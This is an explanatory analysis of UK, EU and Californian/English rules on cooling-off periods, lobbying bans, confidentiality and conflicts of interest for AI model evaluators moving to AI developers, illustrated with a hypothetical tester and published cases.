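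The British Rules depend on grade "and equivalents", whereas the American senior category depends mostly on pay. A tester's salary would not determine her grade, because a department might pay a scarce specialist more than a manager who outranks her.

DSIT's published decisions, which cover people at SCS1, SCS2 and equivalent grades, are a better guide. They include a head of AI engineering and a head of AI incubation, so a technical leader can count as senior. The head of a large AISI team probably would too, while a tester who manages nobody is more likely to be at grade 6 or below. AISI could remove the doubt by publishing which of its grades are equivalent to these. Recruits would then also know how long the Rules would apply to them after they left.

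### What the department can restrict

The usual condition on confidential information bars a leaver indefinitely from using or disclosing "privileged information", which ACOBA defined as non-public official information that someone had because of their post. This covers more than American law clearly does. If the tester found a way past A's safeguards, or knows which tests AISI will run on B's next model, she may not use that information at B, even if it is not a trade secret. She may still use her general skills and experience, so the condition does little to restrict her use of tacit knowledge.

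A lobbying ban prohibits communicating with ministers or officials to influence a decision, policy, contract or grant for the new employer's benefit. Asking AISI for a meeting on B's behalf or introducing a colleague would count as lobbying. But she could publish research, respond to a formal consultation or answer AISI's factual questions. She could also accept an invitation to an AISI workshop, because the government would have started the contact.

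The department can go further by keeping her out of particular parts of B's business or imposing a waiting period. Under the Cabinet Office's guidance, it will advise her not to take the job if conditions and delay cannot reduce the risk enough, which can happen when an applicant has been exposed to commercially sensitive information.

That could easily describe a tester who has seen two rivals' unreleased models. If she has sensitive information that might give B an unfair advantage, the guidance also requires her to show why taking the job would not be improper.

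However, she could point out that she is returning to her old profession, which the guidance treats as a mitigating factor. Many people at AISI came from developers and could make the same argument. It is reasonable for skills and contacts she had before entering government. It is much weaker for what she learned in government, since she learned nothing in her five years at A about how AISI would test B's next model.

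### DSIT's decisions on Lowe and McGregor

DSIT's releases for January 2025 to March 2026 list ten leavers. None had a waiting period, but nine had a lobbying ban lasting between six months and two years.

James Lowe, the only one without a ban, left his post as head of AI engineering on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. DSIT told him not to take part in commercial discussions that could involve Anthropic while he remained in government, and not to use privileged information afterwards. It also told him to check the Rules before accepting any other job during the next two years.

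DSIT publishes the conditions it sets but not its reasons, so outsiders can only guess why Lowe's were so light. DSIT (2026) gave one-year lobbying bans to Liam Wilkinson, the head of AI incubation, who left for an engineering job at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, and to a communications director who joined the England and Wales Cricket Board. These bans weaken the otherwise plausible explanation that an engineer has little need to contact ministers. Lowe may have known nothing valuable about Anthropic's competitors, in which case his conditions would be easy to defend.

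Daisy McGregor's conditions were stricter. She left her job as deputy director for AI international policy on 28 February 2025 and started in Anthropic's external affairs team on 18 March. DSIT immediately recused her from live policy discussions and told her not to engage with the government for three months after her last day. For a year, she also could not lobby the government for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular, or for contracts, business or funding.

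The lobbying ban on McGregor had wide exceptions. She could still build relationships with the government, share Anthropic's research and work on all aspects of the company's memorandum with the government, which was signed on 14 February, two weeks before she left. Because the memorandum covers Anthropic's work with AISI, she could apparently have discussed model evaluations with the institute from June 2025. She could also lobby for a policy that helped every developer equally. A senior American official would have had to wait a year before lobbying her former agency for such a policy.

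Another exception let her work with the government wherever its interests aligned with Anthropic's. All nine lobbying bans contain a similar exception, usually for work "aligned with government policy". This makes sense for a university body or a cricket board, which may need routine contact with officials, but it could permit a great deal at a developer. B and the government both want safe models, so a former tester could describe almost any conversation about safeguards as a shared interest.

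DSIT also seems not to always tailor its published conditions carefully. Charlie Ogilvie, a deputy director who joined Universities UK, received a ban lasting "6 months/one year". The text still has a template's blank in two places where the employer's name should be.

DSIT does not describe Lowe, McGregor or any of the other eight as AISI staff. The only leaver in DSIT (2024), its release for the last quarter of 2023, was a deputy director for onshoring who joined a company called Science Developments. So no one in these releases is identified as an AISI leaver. The releases can't show how many testers joined developers, or what restrictions they faced, because DSIT does not publish decisions about anyone below SCS1.

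### Sunak and Booth-Smith at Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic also hired two senior figures from the previous government. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, became a part-time senior adviser and said he would give his pay to charity. Liam Booth-Smith, his chief of staff in Downing Street, took a full-time job in external affairs. Separate rules for former ministers applied to Sunak, but ACOBA advised on both jobs before it closed.

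For two years after leaving office, neither man could lobby the British government for Anthropic or advise the company on bids and contracts relating to the government's work. Neither could use privileged information at any time. The remaining conditions reflected their different jobs:

| | Sunak | Booth-Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to Anthropic | Only strategy, macroeconomics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time as prime minister | No advice on policies he had specific involvement in or responsibility for |
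| Contact with the UK government for Anthropic | He could not initiate it | He could not have any |
| Contacts abroad and in other organisations | No separate condition | He could not lobby those he had made in government to win business |

Booth-Smith's limit on contact was stricter on paper, but the two men were in nearly the same position, because ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his appointment adds that contact initiated by the government would not break the Rules. The committee worried that Booth-Smith's job in external affairs might lead him to approach officials while Anthropic was building a British presence and promoting its services to the government. It thought people would see any approach from a former prime minister as lobbying, whatever he intended.

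ACOBA found little sign that either job was a reward. Neither man had made decisions specific to Anthropic. Booth-Smith's only contact with the company while in office was a May 2023 meeting with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He attended as an observer and said he did not speak. He later applied for an advertised job.

ACOBA did not make either man wait longer. Booth-Smith had been out of government for more than eleven months and Sunak for fourteen, and the committee reasoned that a new government and fast changes in AI had made much of their information outdated. The two-year conditions on both men ended in the summer of 2026.

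McGregor had a much shorter gap between jobs than Booth-Smith, joining Anthropic 18 days after leaving a job in AI policy. Yet after three months she was allowed to have more contact with the government than he was after a year. Their difference in rank partly explains this. A former chief of staff may have influence across Whitehall, and a two-year lobbying ban was already the norm at his level.

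But rank is a poor guide to what someone knows about a model. ACOBA explained in its letter to Sunak that a prime minister is accountable for the government's work without being involved in every detail. An AISI tester might have no influence over ministers but know exactly how to get past the safeguards on A's next model. She would also be moving straight to B, without the months out of government that had made Sunak's information less useful. Restricting senior people the most is a good way to prevent lobbying, but it may let the people with the most valuable technical information change jobs soonest.

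### The tester at two grades

Suppose B offers the tester a job on 12 January 2026. She wants to leave AISI on 28 February and start at B the next day. Before accepting, she applies to DSIT, describing her work on B's model and what she knows about A. The Rules set no deadline for DSIT to decide. If DSIT takes until 20 March, she will have to start late even though nobody has imposed a waiting period.

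The Rules apply to her until 28 February 2027 at grade 6, or until 28 February 2028 at SCS1. Both grades have the same triggers, and the same department decides.

If DSIT gave her Lowe's conditions, she could start at B on 1 March 2026 at either grade. On Monday 2 March she could phone AISI and argue for a looser testing standard, provided she used no privileged information. She could also represent B in a dispute about the assessment she had half finished in December. American law would bar her from that for as long as the matter lasted, but the British Rules have no such permanent bar. In practice, she would find it hard to argue about her own assessment without using information that only AISI had.

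Under McGregor's conditions, she could still start on 1 March but could have no contact with the government on B's behalf until the end of May. Her lobbying ban would last until 28 February 2027, with the same exceptions for shared interests.

A cautious department might instead impose a six-month wait, keeping her from joining B until the end of August 2026. If the wait was partly meant to let her knowledge of A go out of date, six months might be enough for the details of a particular safeguard, but probably not for A's longer research plans. At SCS1, DSIT could make her wait until 28 February 2028. At grade 6, the limit would presumably be 28 February 2027 unless the department had extended the period for her role.

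Her grade would matter more if she took another job first, such as a year at a university before joining B on 1 March 2027. At grade 6, she would no longer need to apply, although her duty of confidentiality would continue. At SCS1, she would need approval, and DSIT or whichever department had taken over her case could restrict the new job for another year.

Her grade also determines what outsiders can find out. DSIT would publish her name, new employer and conditions if she was at SCS1, but nothing if she was at grade 6. It published its list for January to March 2026 on 25 June, so even at SCS1 she could have been at B for almost four months before outsiders could read her conditions. At either grade, DSIT has to tell B about any conditions, but the Rules do not require it to tell A that someone who tested A's unreleased models now works for a competitor.

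## EU rules for AI Office staff and outside experts

If the hypothetical tester had spent her two years at the AI Office, Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations would require her to notify the European Commission before joining developer B. The Commission would then have 30 working days to forbid the job or attach conditions, and if it did neither, she could take the job. A CAISI tester needs no permission, while an AISI tester may have to wait for her department's approval, however long that takes.

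The present wording of Article 16 comes from *Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 1023/2013*. The *Commission Decision of 29.6.2018 on outside activities and assignments* sets out how the European Commission applies the article to its own staff, including those at the AI Office.

### Giving notice of a new job

For two years after leaving, a former staff member must report any job she intends to take, including unpaid work and work unrelated to her old duties. The exceptions are jobs at other EU institutions, work the Commission itself asks her to do, and unpaid private activities such as charity work, provided they involve no lobbying of former colleagues. Under the British Rules, by contrast, junior officials decide for themselves whether a job needs approval.

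She must file a form at least 30 working days before she intends to start the new job. On it she also declares that she complied with Article 11a, including while she was negotiating the job. That article bars her from handling matters in which she has a personal interest, but it does not define when talks about a job create one. Under American law, an encouraging reply to a recruiter counts as the start of job-seeking, but an AI Office tester has to work out for herself when she should have told her superiors about B.

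The Commission can restrict the job only if it is related to her work in her last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. In deciding whether there is a conflict, officials consider factors such as:

- how closely the job relates to her work in those three years
- whether she would work on specific files for which she was responsible
- whether the move could damage her reputation or the Commission's, for example by casting doubt on her past impartiality
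- whether the employer is a public authority or a private company, or she will be self-employed
- whether she would represent outside interests to the Commission
- whether the job is paid.

The risk to the Commission's reputation is probably the most important of these for a tester. If she cleared B's model in November and joined B in March, people would reasonably question her report even if it was entirely correct.

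The list does not include her knowledge of B's competitors, which is a separate reason for review under the British Rules. The Commission could still consider it, because developers will be reluctant to share unreleased models with an office whose staff take the details to a rival. But Article 16 protects the institution's interests and gives developer A no right to be told about the move or to object to it.

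If a former staff member's new job creates a conflict, the Commission may forbid it or approve it with conditions. For example, it can keep her away from files connected with her last three years of work, or bar professional contact with her former colleagues for a time. Before deciding, it must consult the Joint Committee, which represents both staff and management. Because people have a fundamental right to work, restrictions must be necessary and proportionate, as the European Ombudsman has emphasised. Banning the job would be hard to defend if keeping her off a few projects would solve the problem.

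If the Commission does not notify her of a decision within the 30 working days, it has accepted the job. The period pauses only while the Commission waits for information missing from her form. This rule protects her from indefinite delay, but it also means that an official who misses the deadline has approved the move without conditions, however sensitive her work was.

### The lobbying limit for senior officials

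For 12 months after senior officials leave, the Commission must also "in principle" prohibit them from lobbying its staff for an employer or client on matters they were responsible for in their last three years of service.

"Senior" here means directors-general and directors in the top three grades, not heads of unit. The head of the AI Office's safety unit could therefore leave for a developer without an automatic lobbying ban, although the Commission could impose one as a condition of approving the move.

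The EU limit covers fewer subjects than the American ban for senior staff, which covers every matter before the former agency. A former director of the AI Office could lobby the Commission about a subject she had never handled. But the EU limit applies to contact with staff anywhere in the Commission, so she could not avoid it by taking an old issue to a different department.

The Commission publishes an annual list of the cases it has assessed under this limit. It has no equivalent duty to publish decisions about ordinary testers, so outsiders may never learn that one has moved to a developer, or under what conditions.

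### What she may never disclose

Article 17 forbids current and former staff to disclose information they received in the line of duty, unless they have authorisation or the information is already public. The duty has no time limit and applies whether or not the information is a trade secret.

That makes it broader than the American protections in some important ways. It clearly covers the AI Office's plan for testing B's next model, because the tester received the plan through her job. A weakness she found herself in A's safeguards is a slightly harder case, because she might argue that she discovered it rather than "received" it. That argument seems weak, since she found the weakness using access she had only as an official.

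Article 17 prohibits disclosing information, while the usual British condition also prohibits using it. If the tester knows that a certain attack defeats A's monitoring system, she could use that knowledge to design B's system to resist it without necessarily telling anyone. Her duty under Article 16 to behave with "integrity and discretion" in accepting jobs also lasts indefinitely, but it is a vague guide to which engineering ideas she may use.

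Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives A some further protection. It binds EU staff to professional secrecy even after their duties have ended, and specifically mentions information about companies.

She must also leave behind the tools she built as part of her job. Under Article 18, the Union owns the rights in work that staff do as part of their duties, where it relates to the Union's activities. If she wrote a program that sends a model thousands of disguised requests, she could not take the code to B, although she would still remember how it worked.

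### A competition official's two moves

The best public example of Article 16 in practice concerns a former manager who had worked for more than 20 years in the Commission's competition department, where officials also handle companies' secrets. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission responded to concerns* describes the case without naming the manager.

In July 2021 the manager told superiors about a possible conflict of interest involving a global law firm. The department recused the manager from current cases in which the firm was a target or potential target, or represented one. The manager gave formal notice of the job in August, and on 1 October the Commission approved it with conditions. The manager left on 14 January 2022.

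One condition barred the manager from working, directly or indirectly, on any case they had been responsible for or any related case. The Commission attached a list of the cases and updated it a month after the manager left. The ban had no end date, because the Commission applies it indefinitely to former staff who worked on legal cases. It covered the manager's whole time in the competition department, not just the last three years.

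In July 2024 the manager moved again, to what Euronews (2025) described as a large technology company. The two-year notice period had expired six months earlier, so the Commission didn't have to approve the job, but the old conditions still applied. In November 2024 the manager asked whether they could work on a competition case not on the list, and the Commission replied in December that they could not. The Ombudsman found no maladministration.

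The procedure worked well here, but it depended on the manager reporting the law firm early and asking about the unlisted case when it would have been easy to say nothing.

Competition cases are also easier to list than a model tester's work, because a merger has a name, a file number and a decision. If the Commission listed the version of B's model that the tester assessed, it would then have to decide whether B's next version was "related", since the two might share most of their safeguards. The tester could ask the Commission, as the manager did, but to get a useful answer she might have to reveal what B was planning to release.

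### The tester's move to B

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office could not demand access to developers' models until 2 August 2026. The tester left in February, so this example assumes that A and B had given the office access voluntarily.

B offers her the job on Monday 12 January 2026, and she files her form that day. The Commission has until Monday 23 February to notify her of its decision. If she filed after Friday 16 January, she would be too late to start on 1 March. If the Commission found her form incomplete and she took five working days to supply what was missing, the Commission's deadline would move to 2 March and she would also miss her start date.

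Her job at B clearly relates to her work in the last three years, because she spent only two years at the AI Office and tested B's models for part of that time. The Commission could also easily find that the job might conflict with its interests. The outcome depends on whether the Commission acts.

If it says nothing, she can start on 1 March without any special conditions. She could phone a former colleague on Monday 2 March and argue that the office had misjudged B's model, provided she disclosed nothing confidential to B. The automatic lobbying limit would not apply because she was not a senior official. American law would bar that call if she had worked substantially on the assessment.

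A careful Commission might approve the job but keep her out of B's dealings with the AI Office for two years. It could list the models she had tested and forbid her to work on any dispute about them or on the safeguards she had attacked. It could also bar her from professional contact with the office for the first 12 months. B could still benefit from her general skill at finding weaknesses.

The Commission could also forbid the job, presumably until the two years end on 28 February 2028. That would be as long as the longest waiting period under the British Rules. Unlike those Rules, Article 16 does not provide for paying her while she waits.

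The duty to notify would still apply if she took another job first. If she spent a year at a university and joined B on 1 March 2027, she would have to notify the Commission of both jobs, whereas a British tester at grade 6 would normally be free of the Rules by then. From 1 March 2028 she could join B without telling the Commission, but conditions attached to her first job might still apply, as they did to the competition manager.

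### Contract staff, temporary staff and seconded experts

Many of the AI Office's technical specialists are not permanent officials. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the office in two rounds in 2024. By 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

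Contract and temporary staff have the same duties as officials under Articles 16 and 17. The 2018 decision expressly covers all three groups, so a tester on a short contract must report new jobs for two years after leaving, just as a career official must.

A specialist on a temporary contract is much more likely than a permanent official to need a new job. The European Union's conditions of employment for non-permanent staff allow people who temporarily fill a permanent post a contract of up to four years, renewable once for up to two, so a specialist in her fifth year knows roughly when her job will end. The companies most likely to want her skills are the ones she helps to supervise, and they pay far more than the $55,000 to $120,000 a year that Transformer found advertised for recent AI Office posts.

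The European Ombudsman has said that the Commission should consider the type of contract when it assesses a staff member's move to a new job. A long ban is harsher for someone whose contract has run out than for someone who chose to resign from a permanent post. But both may have tested the same unreleased model shortly before leaving, so its developer has the same reason to worry about either of them.

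Seconded national experts work at the Commission while remaining employed by another organisation, usually a national administration. The 2018 decision does not cover them. A separate Commission decision from 2008 does, and its Article 7 sets out their duties. An expert who returned to her ministry and then left for B would also have to follow her own country's rules, which may have been written to cover her ministry work rather than the models she saw in Brussels.

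The 2018 decision also excludes special advisers, who may keep outside jobs while they advise the Commission. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) reports that four civil society organisations have complained about a possible conflict of interest in the appointment of one such adviser, an envoy for industrial AI.

### Working for a company on unpaid leave

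Commission officials can also take unpaid "leave on personal grounds" to work for a company. They keep their status as officials and can later return to a post. *The EU's Blind Spot on Staff Ethics* (Alemanno, 2026) argues that the lack of independent scrutiny of EU staff is especially serious when officials on this leave join private employers whose interests are connected with their old responsibilities.

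The written rules are stricter for leave than for resignation. The official needs permission before she starts and must apply at least two months ahead. Permission lasts no more than 12 months, after which she must apply again, and the Commission's human resources department must agree to each decision. The rules do not treat silence as consent.

A staff member on leave may not take any job that involves lobbying her institution if this could create even the possibility of a conflict. This rule applies at every grade and throughout the leave. A junior tester working for B while on leave therefore could not lobby the AI Office for B, but one who had resigned could if the Commission had set no conditions.

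Other work is allowed in principle unless it could create a conflict of interest or be incompatible with the institution's interests. In those cases the Commission may refuse it or impose restrictions. An engineering job at B would surely raise a potential conflict for someone who had tested B's models, but the rules do not require the Commission to refuse it.

Her return is a bigger problem than her departure. She could spend a year building B's safeguards and then come back to the office that judges them, with friends at B and perhaps shares in it. Before she resumes work, she must declare any conflict, and the Commission must take measures if it confirms one. She does not have to stay away from B's models for any minimum period. She may also hope to take another period of leave to work at B, and this could influence her more than her fading loyalty to the company.

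### Known moves into and out of the AI Office

Transformer names one AI Office hire from a frontier model developer, Simon Möller, who joined the safety unit from Google. Friederike Grosse-Holz joined the same unit from AISI. The Commission must have checked both for conflicts of interest before hiring them, but it has not published recusal terms. Transformer does not describe Möller's work at Google, so it is unclear whether he would have needed to avoid Google's models.

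At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025. AISI is not an EU institution, so Article 16 would have required them to notify the Commission when they left its service. The Commission would probably have few objections to a move to a public testing body, but the two-year period would continue after they joined AISI. If either of them left for a developer within that period, they would have to notify the Commission again and also follow the British Rules.

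There appear to be no public reports of anyone moving directly from the AI Office to a developer. The number of staff who could make such a move may soon grow. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

### The scientific panel

The AI Act also lets the Commission use outside experts, who keep their ordinary jobs and are not subject to Article 16. Its scientific panel advises the AI Office, helps it develop ways to evaluate models, and can send it a formal alert about a model that may pose a serious risk. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

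The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules on members' independence. Throughout a two-year term, which the Commission can renew, an expert may not be employed by any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect her independence. She may presumably pay for a chatbot subscription, but not accept consultancy work from the company that sells it.

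The ban covers companies far smaller than OpenAI, because many firms provide AI systems of some kind. It does not expressly cover owning shares or working in a university laboratory that has a grant from a developer. Experts must instead declare any interest that people could reasonably see as compromising their independence, including relevant interests of close family members. They must update the declaration whenever their circumstances change, and the Commission publishes it with their CV. A panel member who began serious job talks with B should probably declare them, although the regulation does not mention job-seeking.

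Neither this regulation nor the Staff Regulations requires a minimum period to have passed since someone last worked for a developer. An engineer could leave developer A on a Friday and join the panel the following Monday. The Commission might decide that she was not yet independent enough to appoint. It might also appoint her but give work on A's models to someone else, since it must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks. But she could not know in advance how long her old job could keep her off the panel or away from A's models. In the United States, a government tester in the same position would know that her ordinary recusal lasted a year.

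The panel limits most members' access to confidential information from developers. If the member leading a task needs such information, at least a third of the panel must support the request, which means 20 people when all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then decides whether to ask the developer for it. Only the lead member and the contributors to that task, normally two people, may see the information, and they must first explain how they will protect it.

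All panel members sign a confidentiality declaration and are bound by the treaty's professional secrecy rule, even after they leave. But the regulation does not require them to report their next job and sets no cooling-off period. A member who had seen one company's confidential documents could resign and join another company the next day, while an AI Office employee who had seen the same documents would have to give notice and wait for an answer.

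### Experts who test models under Article 92

Panel members mostly give advice, but Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can do this when a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the company is complying with the act, or to investigate a serious risk. These experts may get access to the model and even its source code, so their position is much closer to that of the hypothetical tester.

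The outside experts the Commission appoints may come from the panel or from elsewhere, but all must meet the act's basic conditions for panel members, including independence from any provider. The act sets no limit on how recently an expert may have worked for a provider. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has criteria for outside evaluators whom developers engage, but these do not cover experts the Commission appoints.

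Regulation 2025/454 covers one conflict that can arise when a panel member takes on an evaluation. Suppose she is drafting advice on how the AI Office should classify B's model, and the Commission then appoints her to test it. If the appointment could compromise her impartiality in the panel work, the Commission must reassign the drafting to another member. This protects her unfinished work for the panel, but it does not clearly protect the evaluation from someone who has, for example, already voted to send an alert about B and would now be testing whether she was right.

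The rules are less clear for an expert from outside the panel. The AI Act requires everyone involved in applying it to respect confidentiality, so she could not give one developer's secrets to another. But the regulation's detailed duties to publish a declaration of interests and keep it up to date are written for panel members. The Commission would be wise to put equivalent duties in her contract, along with a period during which she may not work for the developer or its competitors. Without that period, she could finish evaluating a developer's model in June and start work there in July.

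## Rules at independent evaluators

If the hypothetical tester had spent her two years at METR or Apollo Research, no civil service law would have covered her. An independent evaluator writes its own policy on conflicts of interest and can make it binding through employment contracts. Its agreements with developers add duties about confidentiality and publication. Outside standards and statutes can set further conditions, though most are voluntary or still in draft. A government that buys an evaluator's help can also write rules for its staff into the contract, as the AI Office could when it buys technical assistance from METR.

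### METR's and Apollo's policies

METR says in the public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy that it will mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose any unmitigated ones in its reports on companies. The summary does not mention former employers, job offers or recusal, and it refers readers to a longer policy for details. Still, a recent job at a developer or a pending offer from one is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense of the term.

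METR promises to disclose only conflicts it has not mitigated. Recusing the tester from work on A's model would mitigate the conflict, so METR would not have to disclose it. In a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) explained at some length how its agreement with OpenAI limited its independence, but did not mention any staff member's ties to the company. A reader can't tell whether nobody on the team had such ties or METR had kept those who did away from the work. METR could add a sentence to each report saying which was the case.

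A Canadian government paper, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, proposes broader disclosure. Evaluators would flag potential conflicts of interest when they report results, which could include conflicts they believe they have already resolved.

METR refuses funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Many of those employees own shares in their companies, so a large donor among them could lose money if METR published bad news about their company. METR does use a significant amount of free model access from developers, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A developer that withdrew this access could slow down work unrelated to its own models.

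Apollo Research generally charges the companies it works for, so its published rules start with fees. It refuses work if its pay depends on the outcome. It also refuses other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Under the same rules, anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in a company takes no part in evaluating it.

Shares are a financial interest, and an unpaid bonus probably is too. An accepted job offer should count, since the tester will soon depend on the company for her salary, but an early conversation with a recruiter probably would not. A former employee who has sold all her shares has no financial interest, even if she still feels loyal to her old team. The rule applies only to the company in which the tester holds the interest, so she could keep shares in one company and evaluate a competitor, even though a harsh report on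 the competitor might make her shares more valuable.

Apollo says these rules are only part of its internal policy, so it may have others on past employment or job-seeking. Neither Apollo's published rules nor METR's summary mentions a cooling-off period for people who arrive from a developer or leave to join one.

Good pay can partly substitute for a restriction. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. AISI can't match them, as its ceiling for most staff is £145,000. METR's salaries should make its testers less eager to please a future employer, but developers pay researchers much of their compensation in shares, which METR can't offer because it is a nonprofit.

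### What agreements with developers cover

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

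Anthropic had wider powers over a review that METR carried out in the spring of 2026. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic could redact sensitive information, although METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic could also veto publication, but it used neither power. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact reports but not veto them.

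These terms protect a developer's secrets and give it some control over publication. They do little about an individual tester's conflict of interest, and a long review gives the tester more chances to act on it. For example, METR began its official review of Anthropic's report on 6 March. A small team had access to Anthropic's confidential material and could discuss it with the company's staff in a shared Slack channel. The team sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it shared two versions of the review, one assessing the report as it then stood and another leaving out a significant issue and a minor one that METR expected Anthropic to fix.

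An evaluator can reasonably drop a criticism once a company agrees to correct the fault. However, someone who wanted a job at Anthropic could have conceded too easily at any of these stages, and the channel would have put her in regular contact with possible future colleagues. METR explained the differences between the two versions in an appendix, which is a useful protection because readers can judge whether each change was justified.

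METR's internal rules also limit the information a tester can take with her when she leaves. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, trains new staff by questioning them as a curious outsider might, and checks candidates' backgrounds and references. For each evaluation of an unreleased model, it makes a copy of its analysis code that only the people on that evaluation can open. Staff may not base comments about a developer on non-public information, and METR warns them about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge.

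METR shares its own methods and tasks more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of that work. A tester who left for developer B could therefore tell it a good deal about how METR tests models, though B could learn some of this from METR's website. Her knowledge of developer A's unreleased model would be far more valuable to B, and METR would have to rely on her confidentiality agreement to protect it.

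### Waiting periods in California

METR is based in Berkeley, so it could not simply add a waiting period to the tester's contract. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it stops someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The law has exceptions for people who sell a business or leave a partnership, but not for evaluators.

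The leading case is *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards was a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. His contract barred him, for 18 months after he left, from doing the same kind of work for any client he had served in his last 18 months. The firm argued that the restriction was narrow because he could still work for everyone else, but the California Supreme Court held that the clause was void. A clause barring a METR tester from working for developers whose models she had tested would look very similar.

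The state strengthened the law in 2024. Such clauses are now void wherever and whenever the employee signed them, and an employer breaks the law by including one in a contract or trying to enforce it. The employee can sue for damages and legal fees. An evaluator would therefore take a legal risk by including a waiting period, even if it never intended to enforce it.

Paying testers not to join a developer may not work either. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a term that ended a retired employee's pension if he joined a competitor. If METR promised the tester a bonus in 2027 provided she had not joined a developer, she could join B and make a similar argument that she was still owed the bonus.

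Her duty of confidentiality would still apply, but METR could not easily use it to keep her out of the job. Some American courts will stop a person from taking a job in which she would inevitably use a former employer's secrets, but a California appeal court rejected that approach in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Developer A would therefore need evidence that the tester had misused its secrets or threatened to, and her new job building safeguards for B would not be enough. An evaluator also cannot get around this by defining confidential information very broadly. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeal court struck down confidentiality terms so broad that they effectively barred a man from working in his field.

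A California evaluator has more freedom to make rules for current staff than for former staff. It can require current staff to report job approaches from developers, and it can take them off the relevant tests and cut off their access to confidential files. It could also offer a departing tester three months of paid work on other projects. This would work like a waiting period, but only if she agreed to stay.

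An evaluator could also ask developers not to hire its testers for a time. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a client had promised a consulting firm not to hire any of the firm's employees for a year after the contract ended. The client then hired someone who had never worked on its project. A California appeal court refused to enforce the promise, but left open whether a narrower one, covering only employees who had worked for that client, might be valid. METR could try such a clause with B, covering the handful of people who test B's models. It would need careful legal advice, because agreements between employers about hiring may violate antitrust law.

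### The federal rule and the other states

No federal rule on non-compete clauses overrides these state laws. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule in April 2024 that would have banned nearly all of them, but a federal judge in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. It can still challenge an individual company's clauses as an unfair method of competition.

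Even if the rule had survived, it might not have covered METR, because the commission generally has no authority over genuine nonprofits. In that case, a for-profit evaluator would have had less freedom to impose a waiting period on departing staff than a nonprofit doing the same tests.

Most states enforce a non-compete clause if it is reasonable, although Minnesota has banned almost all new ones since July 2023. An evaluator in New York could therefore try to impose a waiting period that one in Berkeley could not. Moving to New York for this reason would make little sense for an organisation that recruits from the San Francisco Bay Area. The move might not help for long, because a leaver who took a job in California could rely on the 2024 law.

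### Waiting periods in the UK

Apollo Research started in London, where the law gives employers more freedom to restrict what former employees do. English courts presume that such a restriction is unenforceable unless it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Employers usually cite trade secrets, customer relationships or the stability of their workforce as the interest they are protecting.

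Suppose a tester at Apollo in London has a contract that bars her, for six months after leaving, from joining any competitor of a developer whose unreleased model she has seen. Apollo could argue that developers would stop sharing models if its staff took the details straight to rivals. Courts already recognise similar interests, and six months is not an unusual length for such a restriction. A court would probably not enforce a two-year ban on working anywhere in AI.

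A court's response to a waiting period meant to protect the public's trust in her reports is harder to predict. If she cleared B's model in November and joined B in March, Apollo might want to keep her from working there even if she knew nothing useful about B's competitors. Apollo would have to persuade a court that its reputation for impartiality is a business interest like a customer list. That argument is sensible for a company that sells independent assessments, but relying on it would be risky.

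In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a judge may delete unreasonable words from a clause if what is left makes sense without rewriting. A judge will not shorten a two-year restriction to six months, so an evaluator that asks for too long a period may be left with no restriction it can enforce.

Apollo could also use garden leave, in which an employee who has resigned stays on the payroll during her notice period but does no work and has no access to files. With three months' notice, she would resign on 30 November 2025 to join B on 1 March 2026. Apollo would pay her salary during those months, so it has good reason to use garden leave only for people who know something sensitive.

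British law on non-compete clauses may become stricter. In 2023 the government proposed limiting them to three months, and in November 2025 a new government published a working paper with options that included a limit on their length and a complete ban. Either a limit or a ban could affect evaluators, although ministers were thinking mainly about ordinary businesses. An evaluator that wanted a longer wait than the law allowed would need an exemption or a separate law.

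### Terms a tester brings from a developer

The tester may also be bound by restrictions from developer A. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had non-compete clauses of up to a year for some of its British staff, who were paid during that time. If A had employed the tester in London under a six-month clause, she might not have been free to start work on 1 March 2024, because the six months would have ended on 30 June.

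An evaluator does not obviously compete with a company that trains models, so whether the clause applied would depend on its wording. If it covered any organisation that works with A's rivals, she could ask a court to decide whether A needed that much protection.

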